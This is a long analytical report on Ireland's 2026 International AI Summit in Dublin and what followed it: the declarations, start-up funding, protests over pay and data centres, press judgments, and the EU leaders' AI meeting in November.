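Boran did not discuss a difference in scope between the two declarations. The Berlin text gives its strongest protection to the most sensitive data, so a government could provide that protection by keeping health records and security files on suitable European systems. The Dublin signatories promised to help European organisations in general keep control of their data and their AI. Taken literally, the Dublin promise is broader and harder to reconcile with an economy that relies on American cloud companies.

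The Dublin signatories may have thought that a definition from eleven months earlier was enough, but it would have been better to repeat it. The idea of "undue" reliance makes the promise more realistic, because it implies that some reliance is acceptable and that governments should work out which kinds are not.

Boran accepts that Ireland's bet on American companies was rational and has succeeded. They employ people and pay tax, and waste heat from an Amazon data centre warms a university campus in the Dublin suburb of Tallaght. But she argues that a country cannot credibly promise to reduce dependence while selling itself as the best place in Europe "to depend on someone else".

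That is a little too strong. Ireland does not decide which cloud provider a German hospital chooses, and moving an American data centre from Dublin to Frankfurt would not make anyone more independent. But Ireland earns more when American providers do well in Europe, so it has a financial reason to prefer the mildest reading of the pledge it sponsored. The Berlin text helps show that a sincere effort would involve listing the state's most sensitive data, deciding who may hold it, and using some public purchasing to support alternatives. The Irish government does not appear to have announced any of these measures with the Dublin Declaration.

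The Berlin signatories, including Smyth for Ireland, also wanted civil society and academics to help govern digital policy, to give it legitimacy and expertise. Eleven months later, neither group had a speaking slot at the summit where Smyth signed the next declaration.

### Startup Ireland

Enterprise Ireland launched Startup Ireland on the day of the summit. Startup Ireland aims to create 1,000 start-ups and to increase the number of Irish start-ups that reach €1 million in turnover by 20%, according to IrishCentral's *Enterprise Ireland launches Startup Ireland to create 1,000 new businesses* (2026). Two days earlier, Hosford (2026) reported in the Irish Examiner article *Government plans to back 1,000 new start-ups* that the government planned to invest up to €100,000 in each of the 1,000 start-ups.

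The National Accelerator Programme is for start-ups in general. *Enterprise Ireland announces new start-up accelerator at AI Summit* (Kitson, 2026) describes the AI accelerator as its first specialist course. The accelerator is a short course that gives a group of young companies advice and introductions to investors and customers. The details come from ThinkBusiness's *AI accelerator to scale up Irish start-ups*.

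| Part | What it offers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Startup Ireland | Investment in new companies | Up to €100,000 each for 1,000 start-ups |
| National Accelerator Programme | Accelerators for start-ups | €21 million over three years |
| AI accelerator | Twelve weeks of support, with access to technology companies and investors | 10 start-ups; €1 million in credits |

Enterprise Ireland had already announced the €21 million on 6 May as the budget for a programme of accelerators to succeed the National Digital Research Centre, an earlier state-backed accelerator, according to TechCentral.ie's *Enterprise Ireland announces national accelerator programme at Startup Day* (2026). It wanted the new accelerators to reach more regions, overlap less and give founders better access to experienced entrepreneurs. It described the programme as a central pillar of Startup Ireland, which it then expected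 to launch "in the coming weeks". That launch was probably delayed until the summit, where it would get more attention.

If all 1,000 companies in Startup Ireland received the maximum, the state would invest €100 million. Spread over three years, that would roughly match the current rate of spending, since Enterprise Ireland put about €32 million into start-ups in 2025. The agency already had a fund that offered very young companies up to €100,000, so some of Startup Ireland is likely to be existing support under a new name. That may still be worthwhile if founders find it easier to use.

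The AI accelerator is small but well suited to its purpose. Ten companies would get credits averaging €100,000 per company, which start-ups normally spend on cloud computing or access to AI models. Computing is a heavy cost for young AI companies, so the credits could help them more than the accelerator's advice.

They are also hard to reconcile with the declaration, in which the government pledged to reduce critical dependencies. Hosford reported that the accelerator would match Irish companies with Google, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which are American. Technology companies give credits to start-ups partly because founders who build a product on one supplier's systems tend to stay when the free period ends. The government was therefore introducing ten of its most promising AI companies to the suppliers they were most likely to depend on, in the same week that it made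 the pledge.

Most of these founders would probably have chosen the same suppliers anyway, because those companies' models are among the best available. A start-up that used only European technology might also fail before it benefited from its independence. The government could reduce the risk cheaply by adding a European supplier such as Mistral, which was already on the summit's programme, and by teaching the founders to build products that can switch between models.

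Enterprise Ireland does not appear to have published any results from the AI accelerator or a count of new companies, though seven weeks would be too short to expect either. The 20% target for companies reaching €1 million in turnover will be a better test than the number of start-ups, which a state agency can increase by funding weaker ones.

### The cabinet committee and the AI adoption programme

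Martin took his plan for a cabinet committee on AI to his ministers on 13 October, the day before the summit. He was to chair the committee, which would cover regulation and the effects of the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026).

A cabinet committee is a group of ministers who prepare decisions for the full government. It has no budget of its own and cannot make law, but it is useful for settling disputes between departments, and AI causes many of these. The enterprise department wants investment, while other departments are responsible for data protection, schools, hospitals and the electricity supply. Before this committee, the government's main voices on AI were Smyth and Burke, whose department exists to promote business. Because the Taoiseach chairs it, ministers with different priorities have a better chance of being heard.

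The committee's work will be hard for outsiders to follow, because Irish cabinet committees meet in private and freedom of information law exempts most of their papers from release. The government does not seem to have published the new committee's membership or a work plan.

The press reported on one paper, which officials had prepared for a cabinet committee meeting on Monday 16 November. In it, they argued that AI should prompt ministers to rethink how government operates, with the aim of improving services and shortening waiting times, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). The newspaper's summary does not identify the committee. If it was the new one, its first known subject was how the state could use more AI, rather than how to regulate it.

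In October the government also launched a separate scheme, Intelligence: Applied, with €150 million to speed up the use of AI in the economy and the public sector, according to Anglo Celt's *Harness AI* (2026). This was the largest sum connected with AI that month. The scheme is probably the adoption strategy that officials had promised for the summit, and the money may well be the same €150 million that Smyth had mentioned on the eve of the event as funding for training.

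Smyth promoted the programme at the Tallinn Digital Summit in November, presenting it as evidence that Ireland wanted to lead in "applied and trustworthy AI". She also joined discussions with the European Investment Fund, the bank UniCredit and the investment company Burda Principal Investments about raising public and private capital for European innovation. These talks were more directly relevant to sovereignty than most of what the government launched in Dublin, because European AI companies that cannot raise enough money at home often turn to American investors.

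Martin announced the workplace forum at the summit, according to The Irish Times, but it has made less visible progress. It is the unions' best route into AI policy, yet the government does not appear to have made public its members or a date for it to report.

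## Protests in Dublin, 14 October and 7 November

On the morning of the summit, public sector workers on a national strike over pay stood outside the RDS, as did people protesting against the summit. On 7 November, about 2,000 people marched through Dublin to demand a halt to new data centres.

### The public sector strike

More than 300,000 workers went on strike on 14 October, and most schools, colleges and universities closed, according to The Irish Times' *Disruption to public services expected as more than 300,000 workers begin strike* (2026). Patients also lost medical appointments, ABC News reported in *Irish public sector workers strike, leading to school closures* (2026). The day before, The Irish Times' *What services will be affected by the public sector strike* (2026) had described the strike as the biggest action of its kind since 2009.

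The dispute was about pay and does not seem to have involved AI. The last national agreement for public servants ran out at the end of June, and the government and the unions had not agreed a new one. On 11 September, the Irish Congress of Trade Unions announced a one-day strike and said another would follow if necessary, according to The Irish Times' *Disruption to schools and health services likely* (2026). At the end of September, many public servants began a work-to-rule, in which staff do only what their contracts require. Two days before the strike, the unions turned down an invitation to talks from Jack Chambers, the minister responsible for public spending, according to Jess Casey's *Schools and hospitals to be hit* (2026).

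The Irish Examiner published *Dublin AI summit ‘will not be affected by industrial action’* (Hosford, 2026) on 9 October. This assurance was broadly correct, since the event went ahead with its main speakers. But delegates had to pass a picket on their way in, and strikers were picketing public buildings within earshot of the RDS. This was probably uncomfortable for the trade unionists attending, because union members generally refuse to cross a picket line, although the strikers' dispute was with the state and the RDS is a private society.

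The strike also put pressure on Micheál Martin. Kevin Callinan of Fórsa, a leader of the pay campaign, wanted an intervention "from top of Government" to break the deadlock, according to The Irish Times' *Unions urge Taoiseach to intervene in bid to avert public sector strike* (2026). Carolan thought Martin probably left the summit early because of domestic politics, which the strike dominated that day. Martin's promise at the summit that AI would not displace public servants may have been partly meant for the strikers.

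The government expected the unions to be less reluctant to negotiate after the strike. Some unions gave their members no strike pay, so those members lost money by striking, according to The Irish Times' *Government banking on unions’ reluctance to start negotiations easing after today’s strike* (2026). The two sides apparently settled in November. The University Times, Trinity College Dublin's student newspaper, carried the headline "Pay Agreement Reached, Strikes Called Off" in the news list beside its article *Gardaí Confrontation at Palestine Protest During EU Summit, Public Order Unit Called* (2026).

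### The protest against the summit

In *Protest to take place at International AI Summit in Dublin next week*, Lily Casey (2026) of the music and politics magazine Hot Press named three groups planning to protest at the RDS: People Before Profit, Your Tech = Their Deaths, and Pals for Palestine Ireland. Casey described them as "some of the groups", so others probably took part. People Before Profit is a socialist party with seats in the Irish parliament. The names of the other two suggest that their main concerns were military technology and the Palestinian cause.

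There is no reliable count of the protesters. Carolan, who walked past them, described them as "a cluster", which suggests dozens rather than thousands. She mentioned security and identity checks but no clashes or arrests.

The groups do not appear to have published a joint list of demands. According to Carolan, their placards were about the military, environmental and social uses and effects of AI, and the protesters were among those who criticised the event for lacking independent or critical voices. The unions and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission had made a similar complaint months earlier.

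**Military use.** The protesters directed this argument at the companies inside, including Google and Amazon, which have a contract known as Project Nimbus to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google says the contract is not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. Critics doubt that a supplier can keep such uses separate from others once a government has access to general-purpose computing and AI.

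In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, mostly in the Netherlands, with a smaller amount of data in Ireland. The next month Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some services after an internal review found evidence supporting parts of the report. Brad Smith, the summit's keynote speaker, announced that decision.

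Smith could reasonably have cited Microsoft's action as proof that the company enforces its rules. It also supports the protesters' argument, because Microsoft acted only after journalists reported what its customer was doing. The Irish government has been among Israel's strongest critics in the EU, so the use of Irish servers for this purpose would have been a fair subject for the summit's infrastructure sessions.

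European AI law offers the protesters little help, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, however dangerous they are. Military AI seems to have mattered most to some of the protesters, but it was not among the department's three themes for the summit, so speakers could discuss "trustworthy" AI without addressing it.

The environmental argument is easier to connect with Irish policy because the country's data centres use so much electricity. The protesters' social argument is harder to reconstruct, but it may have covered jobs, surveillance and the power of large companies, which were all on the programme of the Counter Summit the previous weekend. Someone could accept one of these arguments and reject the others. For example, a data centre that ran entirely on wind power could still serve an army, and a person who opposes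 military contracts might welcome AI in hospitals.

### The march on 7 November

The march against data centres was the larger protest and had a clearer demand, a moratorium. Friends of the Earth Ireland organised it and planned for people from communities facing large developments to lead it from the Garden of Remembrance to the Dáil (*Join our protest for a data centre moratorium*, 2026). The Irish Times' *‘They are tearing communities apart’* (2026) called it the first national protest against data centres.

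RTÉ estimated that 2,000 people took part, according to Bloomberg's *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026). Friends of the Earth gave the same figure in a statement, which the Westmeath Examiner printed in *March in Dublin to demand immediate moratorium on new data centres* (2026). RTÉ may have got its figure from the organisers, so the agreement is only weak confirmation. The main press reports do not mention arrests in Dublin.

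The march was part of a Europe-wide campaign called Stop Dirty Data Centres. Almost 100 protests were planned in 16 countries, according to The Irish Times' *‘All the benefit is for Big Tech’* (2026), while Friends of the Earth had earlier counted 80. Bloomberg reported that about 1,300 people gathered in Helsinki. If these figures are right, Dublin's protest was bigger than Helsinki's, although Ireland and Finland have similar populations.

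### What a moratorium would mean

The protesters wanted a moratorium, or temporary ban, on all new data centres until their full environmental and social effects had been properly assessed, according to Czinkóczi (2026) in *Írországban és Finnországban is tüntettek az adatközpontok elszaporodása ellen*, a report on the Hungarian site 444 that draws on RTÉ's coverage. Rosi Leonard, who leads Friends of the Earth's data-centre campaign, also wanted "firm limits" on the expansion of existing sites and an independent assessment of the risks to energy and water. She said the government could not "keep approving expansion and leave the public to pick up the bill" (Conlon, 2026, *Thousands march in Dublin calling for a moratorium on data centres*).

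Ireland has already tried something similar. By 2021 EirGrid was warning of possible blackouts in Dublin, and the energy regulator imposed an effective moratorium there, according to AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland’s Data Center Crisis Means for the EU’s AI Sovereignty Plans*. But data centres' share of electricity kept growing, because companies could still fill and expand sites that already had grid connections. That experience supports Leonard's second demand, because a ban on new sites alone would still allow much of the growth, including projects that already have contracts for connections up to 2030.

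In December 2025 the regulator replaced the freeze with conditions. New data centres must cover 80% of their electricity needs from renewable sources and provide generators or batteries that can support the grid. Czinkóczi reported that the protesters thought the 80% rule was not enough. They have a point, because data centres run day and night. A company can buy enough wind power over a year to meet the rule and still depend on gas during a calm week. Wind power used by a data centre also cannot replace fossil fuels elsewhere, unless the company has paid for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built.

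A moratorium has drawbacks as well. Companies might build in another country instead. Moving a data centre from Ireland to Sweden, where electricity is cleaner, would probably reduce emissions, but moving it to Poland would not. A ban on all new sites would also stop European companies from building the independent computing capacity that the Irish government had just promised to support in the Dublin Declaration.

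### Electricity bills

The protesters' two recurring complaints were energy bills and a lack of transparency, according to The Irish Times' report of the march. The main evidence on bills is a study commissioned by two campaign groups, Friends of the Earth and Beyond Fossil Fuels. Conlon reported the study's estimate that households paid €715 million more for electricity from 2015 to 2023 because of the growth in data centres.

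Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. In Ireland's wholesale market, the most expensive power station needed at a given moment generally sets the price for all stations. Extra demand from data centres can bring a costlier gas-fired station into use, and everyone then pays more. The grid also needs new lines and substations to supply data centres, and customers share the cost.

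The €715 million is roughly €390 for each of about 1.8 million households over the nine years, or a little over €40 a year. That is a real cost, especially for people already behind on their bills, but it is too small to be the main reason Irish electricity is expensive. The study's sponsors wanted a particular policy, so an independent estimate would be more persuasive.

How the state divides grid costs may matter more in future. At a protest outside the Dáil in October 2025, Friends of the Earth objected that the regulator had proposed lower grid costs for data centres and higher ones for households, according to Dublin People's *Dáil protest over data centres as families face soaring bills* (2025). The organisation said almost 300,000 households were in arrears on their electricity bills. The government could address this complaint without a moratorium by making data centres pay for more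 of the grid they use.

### Secrecy and local decisions

The complaint about secrecy is partly about planning. In Naas, County Kildare, campaigners wanted a review of decisions made in 2021 and more openness about how land was zoned for data centres, according to the Kildare Nationalist's *Campaigners demand review of Naas data centre land zoning*. Residents were worried about air quality, the electricity supply and an underground water source, the Curragh Aquifer. The campaign supported a national moratorium but said it was not against technology or progress.

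The request for a review is reasonable. The 2021 decisions came before the boom in generative AI, so councillors could not have known how much demand for computing would grow. A review would also let developers show how much water and power they expect to use.

In 2022 South Dublin County Council banned new data centres in its development plan, on a proposal from Madeleine Johansson of People Before Profit. Peter Burke, the minister in charge of the 2026 summit, was then a junior minister responsible for local government. He overturned the ban because he thought it conflicted with national policy, according to People Before Profit's *South Dublin County Council Passes Motion on Data Centre Moratorium*. The Echo reported in *Protest outside Minister’s office over data centre ruling* that Johansson and Paul Murphy, a member of parliament for the party, led a protest outside Burke's office.

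National governments have good reasons to overrule councils on infrastructure, since every council might otherwise refuse what the whole country needs. But the councillors' concern was not just local, because the electricity grid is national too, and the regulator was restricting connections around Dublin at about the time Burke overturned the ban.

### The government's and the industry's case

Neither the government nor the data-centre industry seems to have answered the march directly. The government had set out its case in June in a €100,000 study, probably the KPMG report for Burke's department. According to Czinkóczi, the study credited data centres with adding €22 billion to the economy since 2010, creating 17,000 jobs and bringing in €2.8 billion in tax.

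Friends of the Earth gives a much lower figure for jobs, 3,300, and accuses the government of deliberately misleading the public in its report. Both figures may be right, because the organisation counts only direct employees of data centres, while the government's figure probably includes construction workers and suppliers. The lower figure is a better measure of the permanent jobs at a finished site, and the higher one of the industry's overall effect on employment.

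The tax figure, roughly €175 million a year, is the strongest part of the government's case. It is about twice the annual cost to households in the campaigners' own study. However, the tax goes to the state, while the extra cost falls on anyone with an electricity bill, including people on low incomes. The government would have a better answer to Leonard's question about "who benefits and who pays" if it used some of that revenue to reduce those people's bills.

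The industry generally argues that its long-term contracts help finance wind and solar farms, and that cloud companies employ many more people in Ireland than work in the data centres. Both claims have some merit. But a company can employ software engineers in Dublin and keep its servers elsewhere, so keeping those jobs does not necessarily require Ireland to add more data centres.

### How far the protests were connected

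People Before Profit is the best-documented link between the summit protest and the march. The party was among the groups due to protest at the RDS, and one of its councillors, Jess Spear, had worked with Friends of the Earth on a motion for a national moratorium. South Dublin County Council passed the motion. The entry *Friends of the Earth* on Lobbying.ie, the official register of lobbying, lists three meetings with Spear about the motion, as well as phone calls and more than ten WhatsApp messages.

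This shows that a party and a campaign group cooperated on a shared aim, but not that they organised the two protests together. Hot Press did not name Friends of the Earth among the groups going to the RDS, though its list was incomplete. The march would almost certainly have taken place without a summit in Dublin, because it was held on the European day of action. Friends of the Earth had also called for a freeze on new data centres on 22 September, three weeks before the summit, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre expansion ‘a runaway train taking Ireland away from climate targets’* (2026).

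Hot Press also tagged its preview of the march, Lily Casey's *Major protest to take place in Dublin* (2026), with the name of the summit. The tag is weak evidence, because it shows only that someone at the magazine thought the march and the summit were related.

Activists had combined the two causes before. In November 2024, members of Extinction Rebellion Ireland interrupted the Irish government's chief information officer at a data-centre conference, also at the RDS. They chanted against the military use of AI on Palestinians and demanded a moratorium on data centres, according to a campaign page titled *Data centres*. The day before the Dublin march, two groups protested at a data centre Microsoft was building in Amsterdam. One objected to the social and environmental effects of the AI boom, and the other to Microsoft's work for the Israeli army and the American immigration authorities.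 Some of the protesters outside the summit may well have joined the march on 7 November, but nobody seems to have counted them.

On 14 November The University Times' *Over 1000 March for Climate at Garden of Remembrance* (2026) reported a separate climate march along a similar route, timed to coincide with the UN climate conference in Turkey. The protesters named AI data centres, along with fossil fuels and fracking, as obstacles to climate action.

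## How the press and public figures judged the summit

Newspapers reported plenty of what people said at the RDS on 14 October, but few commentators published an opinion of the summit itself. Most of those who did had a stake in the matter, as campaigners, business advisers or, in one case, the state agency that had helped set the agenda.

### What the news reports covered

The Irish Times gave the speeches more space than any other outlet. Its headlines covered Martin's promise to public servants, the warning from Google DeepMind, and Brad Smith's forecast that AI's effect on jobs could take 25 years. A fourth report, *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026), quoted Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, who wanted the right balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities. The newspaper's description of Hassabis makes him a more likely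 source of the "early warning shots" remark than his fellow co-founder Shane Legg.

Two of these headlines were about safety, two were about jobs, and none was about European competitiveness, the official theme. This doesn't prove that speakers neglected the theme, since editors tend to prefer warnings to discussions of productivity. But anyone who followed the summit through the newspapers would have thought it was mainly about the dangers of AI.

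Some reporters repeated the government's description of the event without checking it against the programme. On 9 October, Hosford wrote in the Irish Examiner that the summit would bring together "EU heads of state", although Martin was the only head of government with a speaking slot. The day before the summit, the Anglo Celt called it one of the year's most significant gatherings of AI leaders and policymakers in Europe. The paper is based in Cavan, in Niamh Smyth's constituency, so it had a local interest in her.

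The business and technology press paid more attention to the money for start-ups and to the Dublin Declaration. Kitson gently mocked the summit in the title of his podcast on the declaration, "Dublin declares AI is a good thing". His guest, Ronan Kelly of the data-centre industry group Digital Infrastructure Ireland, discussed why data centres need not be a "wedge issue".

### Editorials, critics and the opposition

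The Irish Times (2026) published an editorial on the day of the summit headlined "who controls the machines?" The editorial called the questions raised by AI's acceleration "real, serious and potentially existential". It focused more on who controls the technology than on whether the government had organised a good conference.

On 17 September, before the summit, an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) called for a pause and said governments needed an international agreement because "the industry cannot set its own rules". The accompanying photograph showed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had himself called for a slowdown. By the editorial's reasoning, a summit dominated by executives was a poor place to decide who should make the rules.

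The Irish Times also has a commercial interest in the subject, because its editor wants AI companies to pay for the journalism they use. The paper was therefore not a neutral judge of these companies, although the copyright dispute gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk of a catastrophe.

O'Dochartaigh (2026), an accounting academic at Dublin City University, also criticised the programme in an Irish Examiner article, *Environment a major blind spot in the AI Summit agenda*. She wrote that the EU was pushing a "massive AI expansion" out of concern for digital sovereignty. Her article appeared shortly after 1 a.m. on 14 October, so she was judging the agenda rather than anything said on stage.

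"Blind spot" is a little too strong, because the department's infrastructure theme included sustainable energy. But a panel can discuss how to power more data centres without asking how many Europe needs, and no environmental group had a speaking slot.

Her point about sovereignty is the more interesting one. Total electricity use goes up if Europe builds its own computing capacity on top of what American companies would have built anyway, but emissions could fall if European data centres replace American ones, since EU electricity is on average cleaner than US electricity. Supporters of digital sovereignty rarely say which of these they expect.

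Opposition politicians were more active before the summit than after it. Sinéad Gibney got the government to disclose part of the cost, and People Before Profit planned a protest outside. No opposition party appears to have published a considered verdict on the summit in the days after it. The public sector strike was a far bigger political story that week and probably took most of their attention.

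### The branding verdict

In the best-known judgment of the summit, published that evening in Tech Policy Press, Liz Carolan wrote that the government would probably be happy because it had achieved its main goal. Several attendees had told the publication that they thought this goal was mostly "a national branding exercise", meant to make Ireland look innovative and far removed from the potato fields in Seamus Heaney's poem.

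The only direct evidence for the branding claim in Carolan's article is the opinion of those attendees, and it is weak. She does not name them, say how many there were or describe their jobs. She also says they "surmised" the goal, which means they were guessing at the government's motives. Their guess still has some value, because many people in the audience worked in policy and had probably seen similar events in other countries.

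She also describes the smoke machines, giant screens and dancers. These show that the organisers wanted a spectacle, but technology companies often put on similar shows, and a government could do the same and still take the conference seriously.

The shortage of critical voices is much better documented, since anyone could count the names on the agenda. It is evidence that the event was one-sided, but not necessarily that it was a branding event. A government could hold a one-sided meeting to write policy with industry behind closed doors, which would worry critics more than a publicity exercise. It could also invite a few critics to improve its image.

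The best evidence for Carolan's verdict is that ministers were open about wanting to promote the country. In a June statement from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, Martin said the summit would be "showcasing Ireland's role as a European leader in AI innovation and investment". Pulse+IT, a digital-health news site, reprinted launch statements that include a promise to show "what Irish leadership looks like on the world stage".

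It is harder to say whether branding was the main aim. The government also used the day to launch a declaration and a start-up programme, and had planned a cabinet committee to go with them. A sceptic could reply that these were part of the branding, because ministers could have announced them all without a summit.

The claim that Ireland achieved the goal has the least support. Carolan offers no evidence that anyone thought better of Ireland afterwards. The government does not appear to have published a survey of investors before and after the summit or a list of projects that companies agreed to because of it, either of which would have helped. If the music-industry witnesses whose November testimony The Irish Times reported were right, Ireland already had a reputation for soft regulation of AI, which was not entirely the reputation its ministers wanted.

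Four days later, Carolan (2026) made a sharper version of her argument in the Irish Examiner article *Who was the Government AI conference actually for?* She wrote that Ireland's strategy of attracting foreign investment had become "a pair of golden handcuffs", a term for rewards so generous that an employee can't afford to leave. She said the government's deference to large technology companies showed this.

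Carolan wrote both articles, so they count as one opinion. She founded Digital Action, which campaigns for better standards from technology companies, and she had criticised the programme before the event. But she attended the summit and described it in detail, so her account is more useful than one based only on the agenda.

### The case for the summit

Ministers could accept most of what Carolan wrote about branding and still defend the event. Ireland competes for investment with larger countries that have more engineers and cheaper electricity. Bringing executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia together with Irish ministers for a day is a fairly ordinary way to do that. Martin called AI a "generational opportunity" for Europe in June. If he is right, a government that did nothing to attract AI companies would be neglecting its job.

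The known cost was also small. A job in Ireland that pays €100,000 a year brings the state roughly €45,000 in income tax and social insurance. Eight such new jobs would repay the €341,000 from the presidency budget within a year. Including the two state agencies' contributions would raise the number of jobs needed, but one medium-sized investment would probably still create enough.

IDA Ireland made the most developed case, in The Irish Times' *Ireland can capture the AI dividend while mitigating the risks* (19 October 2026). According to the article, the agency's role is to help the 1,800 multinationals already in Ireland "expand their mandates" and to attract the next generation of AI investment. A mandate here is the work a parent company gives its Irish branch. For example, a company that only sells software from Dublin might be persuaded to develop some of it there too.

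This is a sensible strategy. A company that already has offices, staff and a tax history in a country can expand there more easily than a newcomer can set up. Engineers and compliance staff are also harder to move than a sales team, so a wider mandate gives the company more reason to stay. The article mentioned Anthropic, which had announced 200 Irish jobs in engineering, operations, sales and compliance.

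But Anthropic announced those jobs in March, seven months before the summit. They show that Ireland can attract AI companies and suggest it could do so without this event. The 200 jobs are also far fewer than Covalen planned to cut in May.

The size of the "AI dividend" is uncertain too. *Ireland as an AI hub* (Travers 2025), written by IDA Ireland's head of technology, cited forecasts that AI could add €250 billion to the Irish economy by 2035. The number probably comes from a report by Trinity College's business school and Microsoft, which sells AI. In Ireland a rise in output may also consist largely of foreign companies' profits, so the country's statisticians publish a second measure of the economy that excludes much of that profit. Residents gain from such profits mainly through wages and corporation tax, and the official budget watchdog already thinks the state relies too heavily on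 that tax.

IDA Ireland also had an interest in the summit's reputation. The agency would be unlikely to tell investors that the event had been one-sided or that Ireland had too many investors.

Business groups mostly supported the summit beforehand. In August, Dublin Chamber's *Ireland to launch European AI Innovation Month in Dublin* (2026) welcomed the emphasis on turning research into practical applications for companies and public services. AmCham Ireland, which represents American companies in the country, used its policy paper *Artificial Intelligence* to ask the government to act quickly and to champion AI "at home and abroad", with "practical regulations" and appropriate safeguards. The paper was not about the summit, but its requests were broadly in line with the programme at the RDS.

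*Ireland's AI moment* (2026), published in The Irish Times on 2 November, was friendlier in its criticism. It argued that Ireland should develop and sell valuable AI products as well as adopt them. The newspaper tagged the article with the name of Matheson, a corporate law firm, so the writer probably works there. The firm would gain from more technology companies, whether Irish or foreign. Even so, the argument points to a real weakness in the programme, which offered more to companies that use AI than to researchers who might found a company.

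Carolan and IDA Ireland disagree less about the facts than their articles suggest, since both describe a country whose prosperity depends on multinationals. The agency sees those companies as a base to build on, whereas Carolan thinks they have left the government unable to refuse them anything. The way to test her view is to see what Ireland does when its interests as a regulator conflict with those of the companies.

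Ireland's record with large technology companies is mixed. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, and the government fought the order in court alongside Apple until it lost in 2024. Ireland's independent data-protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but only after a board of European regulators insisted on it. Martin risked little by supporting mandatory testing of frontier models in September, because Ireland had no immediate power to impose it.

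### Attention outside Ireland

The summit drew little attention abroad, and foreign journalists who came to Dublin that week often wrote about something else.

| Subject | Irish coverage | Foreign coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers' views on AI safety | The Irish Times | AFP, on Brad Smith's remarks the day before |
| The event itself | Opinion pages of The Irish Times and the Irish Examiner | Carolan, in Tech Policy Press |
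| Money for start-ups | Irish Examiner, TechCentral.ie, ThinkBusiness | IrishCentral, for the Irish diaspora |
| Workers' concerns | The Irish Times | NPR, on the Counter Summit |
| The public sector strike | Most national media | ABC News |

Carolan, who called Ireland's investment strategy "our" strategy in the Irish Examiner, wrote the most detailed foreign account of the summit. Before the event, Digital Watch's *Dublin International AI Summit to spotlight Europe’s AI ambitions* passed on the official announcement to international readers interested in digital policy.

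Politico and Euronews do not appear to have covered the October summit in depth. RTÉ, the Irish Independent and the Business Post very likely covered it, but none seems to have published a prominent verdict of its own.

Foreign interest was greater a month later, when the EU's heads of government met in Dublin to discuss AI. Euronews covered that meeting in *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026), as did Stanciuc (2026) for The Next Web in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*. The word "first" is defensible because the Irish government, not the EU's leaders, held the October summit, but it is unlikely to have pleased the people who had spent a year promoting that event.

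The summit received little coverage abroad, which is limited evidence that the branding did not work. IDA Ireland promotes the country to a few hundred executives who decide where their companies expand, and some of them attended. They have not published their opinions of Ireland, which matter more to the agency than an article in Politico.

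## The EU leaders' meeting on AI in Dublin, 13 November

On Friday 13 November 2026, a month after the summit at the RDS, the leaders of the 27 EU countries met at the Convention Centre in Dublin's docklands for their first discussion devoted to AI. António Costa called and chaired the meeting as president of the European Council, in which the national leaders set the EU's political direction. Ireland was chairing a separate body, the Council of the EU, so Micheál Martin hosted the meeting but did not control its agenda.

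For the October summit, the Irish government had invited about 1,500 people to the RDS, streamed the speeches and given most of the stage to company executives. In November, Costa brought together the 27 leaders and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, with two outside guests. The purpose was "open political discussion and strategic reflection", according to the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, and leaders hold such discussions in private. Like the October summit, the meeting could not pass laws, but the leaders' governments must all agree to the EU's long-term budget, and much of the EU's spending on AI depends on that budget.

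The EU leaders were already in Dublin for the European Political Community summit, held at the same venue on Thursday. The Community is a loose forum that includes non-EU countries such as Britain and Ukraine. About 50 leaders came, and Stanciuc reported that Martin called it the biggest gathering of international leaders Ireland had ever hosted. The summit was mainly about security and the economy, and *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference* (2026) covered its results.

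### Why Costa wanted a leaders' discussion

Costa sent his invitation, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, on 3 November. He wrote that the leaders now needed "a first dedicated discussion" of what AI could offer and how it was changing Europe's economies, citing the speed of AI's development. On X he listed three subjects: competitiveness, "AI sovereignty", and Europe's part in international cooperation on AI governance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026).

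Costa had used this kind of meeting before. Shortly before taking office in late 2024, he said he wanted leaders to discuss broad strategic questions from time to time without having to reach conclusions, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's article *European Council President convenes EU leaders for informal meeting in February*. At a formal summit, all 27 leaders have to accept a written text, and they can spend hours on its wording. An informal meeting frees them from that, but it also lets them leave without committing to anything.

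The first of these meetings, in February 2025, was about defence. A year later, in *Informal EU leaders' retreat of 12 February 2026*, Costa wrote that it had given European defence a "strong boost" and that he wanted to do the same for competitiveness. Leaders backed a large increase in defence spending a month after the 2025 meeting, though probably more because of Russia's war and doubts about American protection than because of Costa's choice of format. Still, the example shows that a discussion without conclusions can come shortly before real decisions.

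### Mensch and Hinton

Costa's two guests were Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Mensch was to speak about Europe's position in the global AI industry, and Hinton about safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the wider effects on society, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Both men took part, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026).

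Nobody appears to have published what Mensch told the leaders. His company, Mistral, is the best-known European developer of general-purpose models, and it would gain from cheaper computing power in Europe and from governments that prefer European suppliers. In July 2025 he was among the executives who asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. He was a sensible person to ask about what European developers lack, but the leaders heard from no company that buys AI. Such a company might care more about the price and quality of AI than about where it comes from.

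Hinton's message is better known. He warned that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI, according to the Irish Examiner article *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026). It is unclear whether he used the word in the meeting or only in public.

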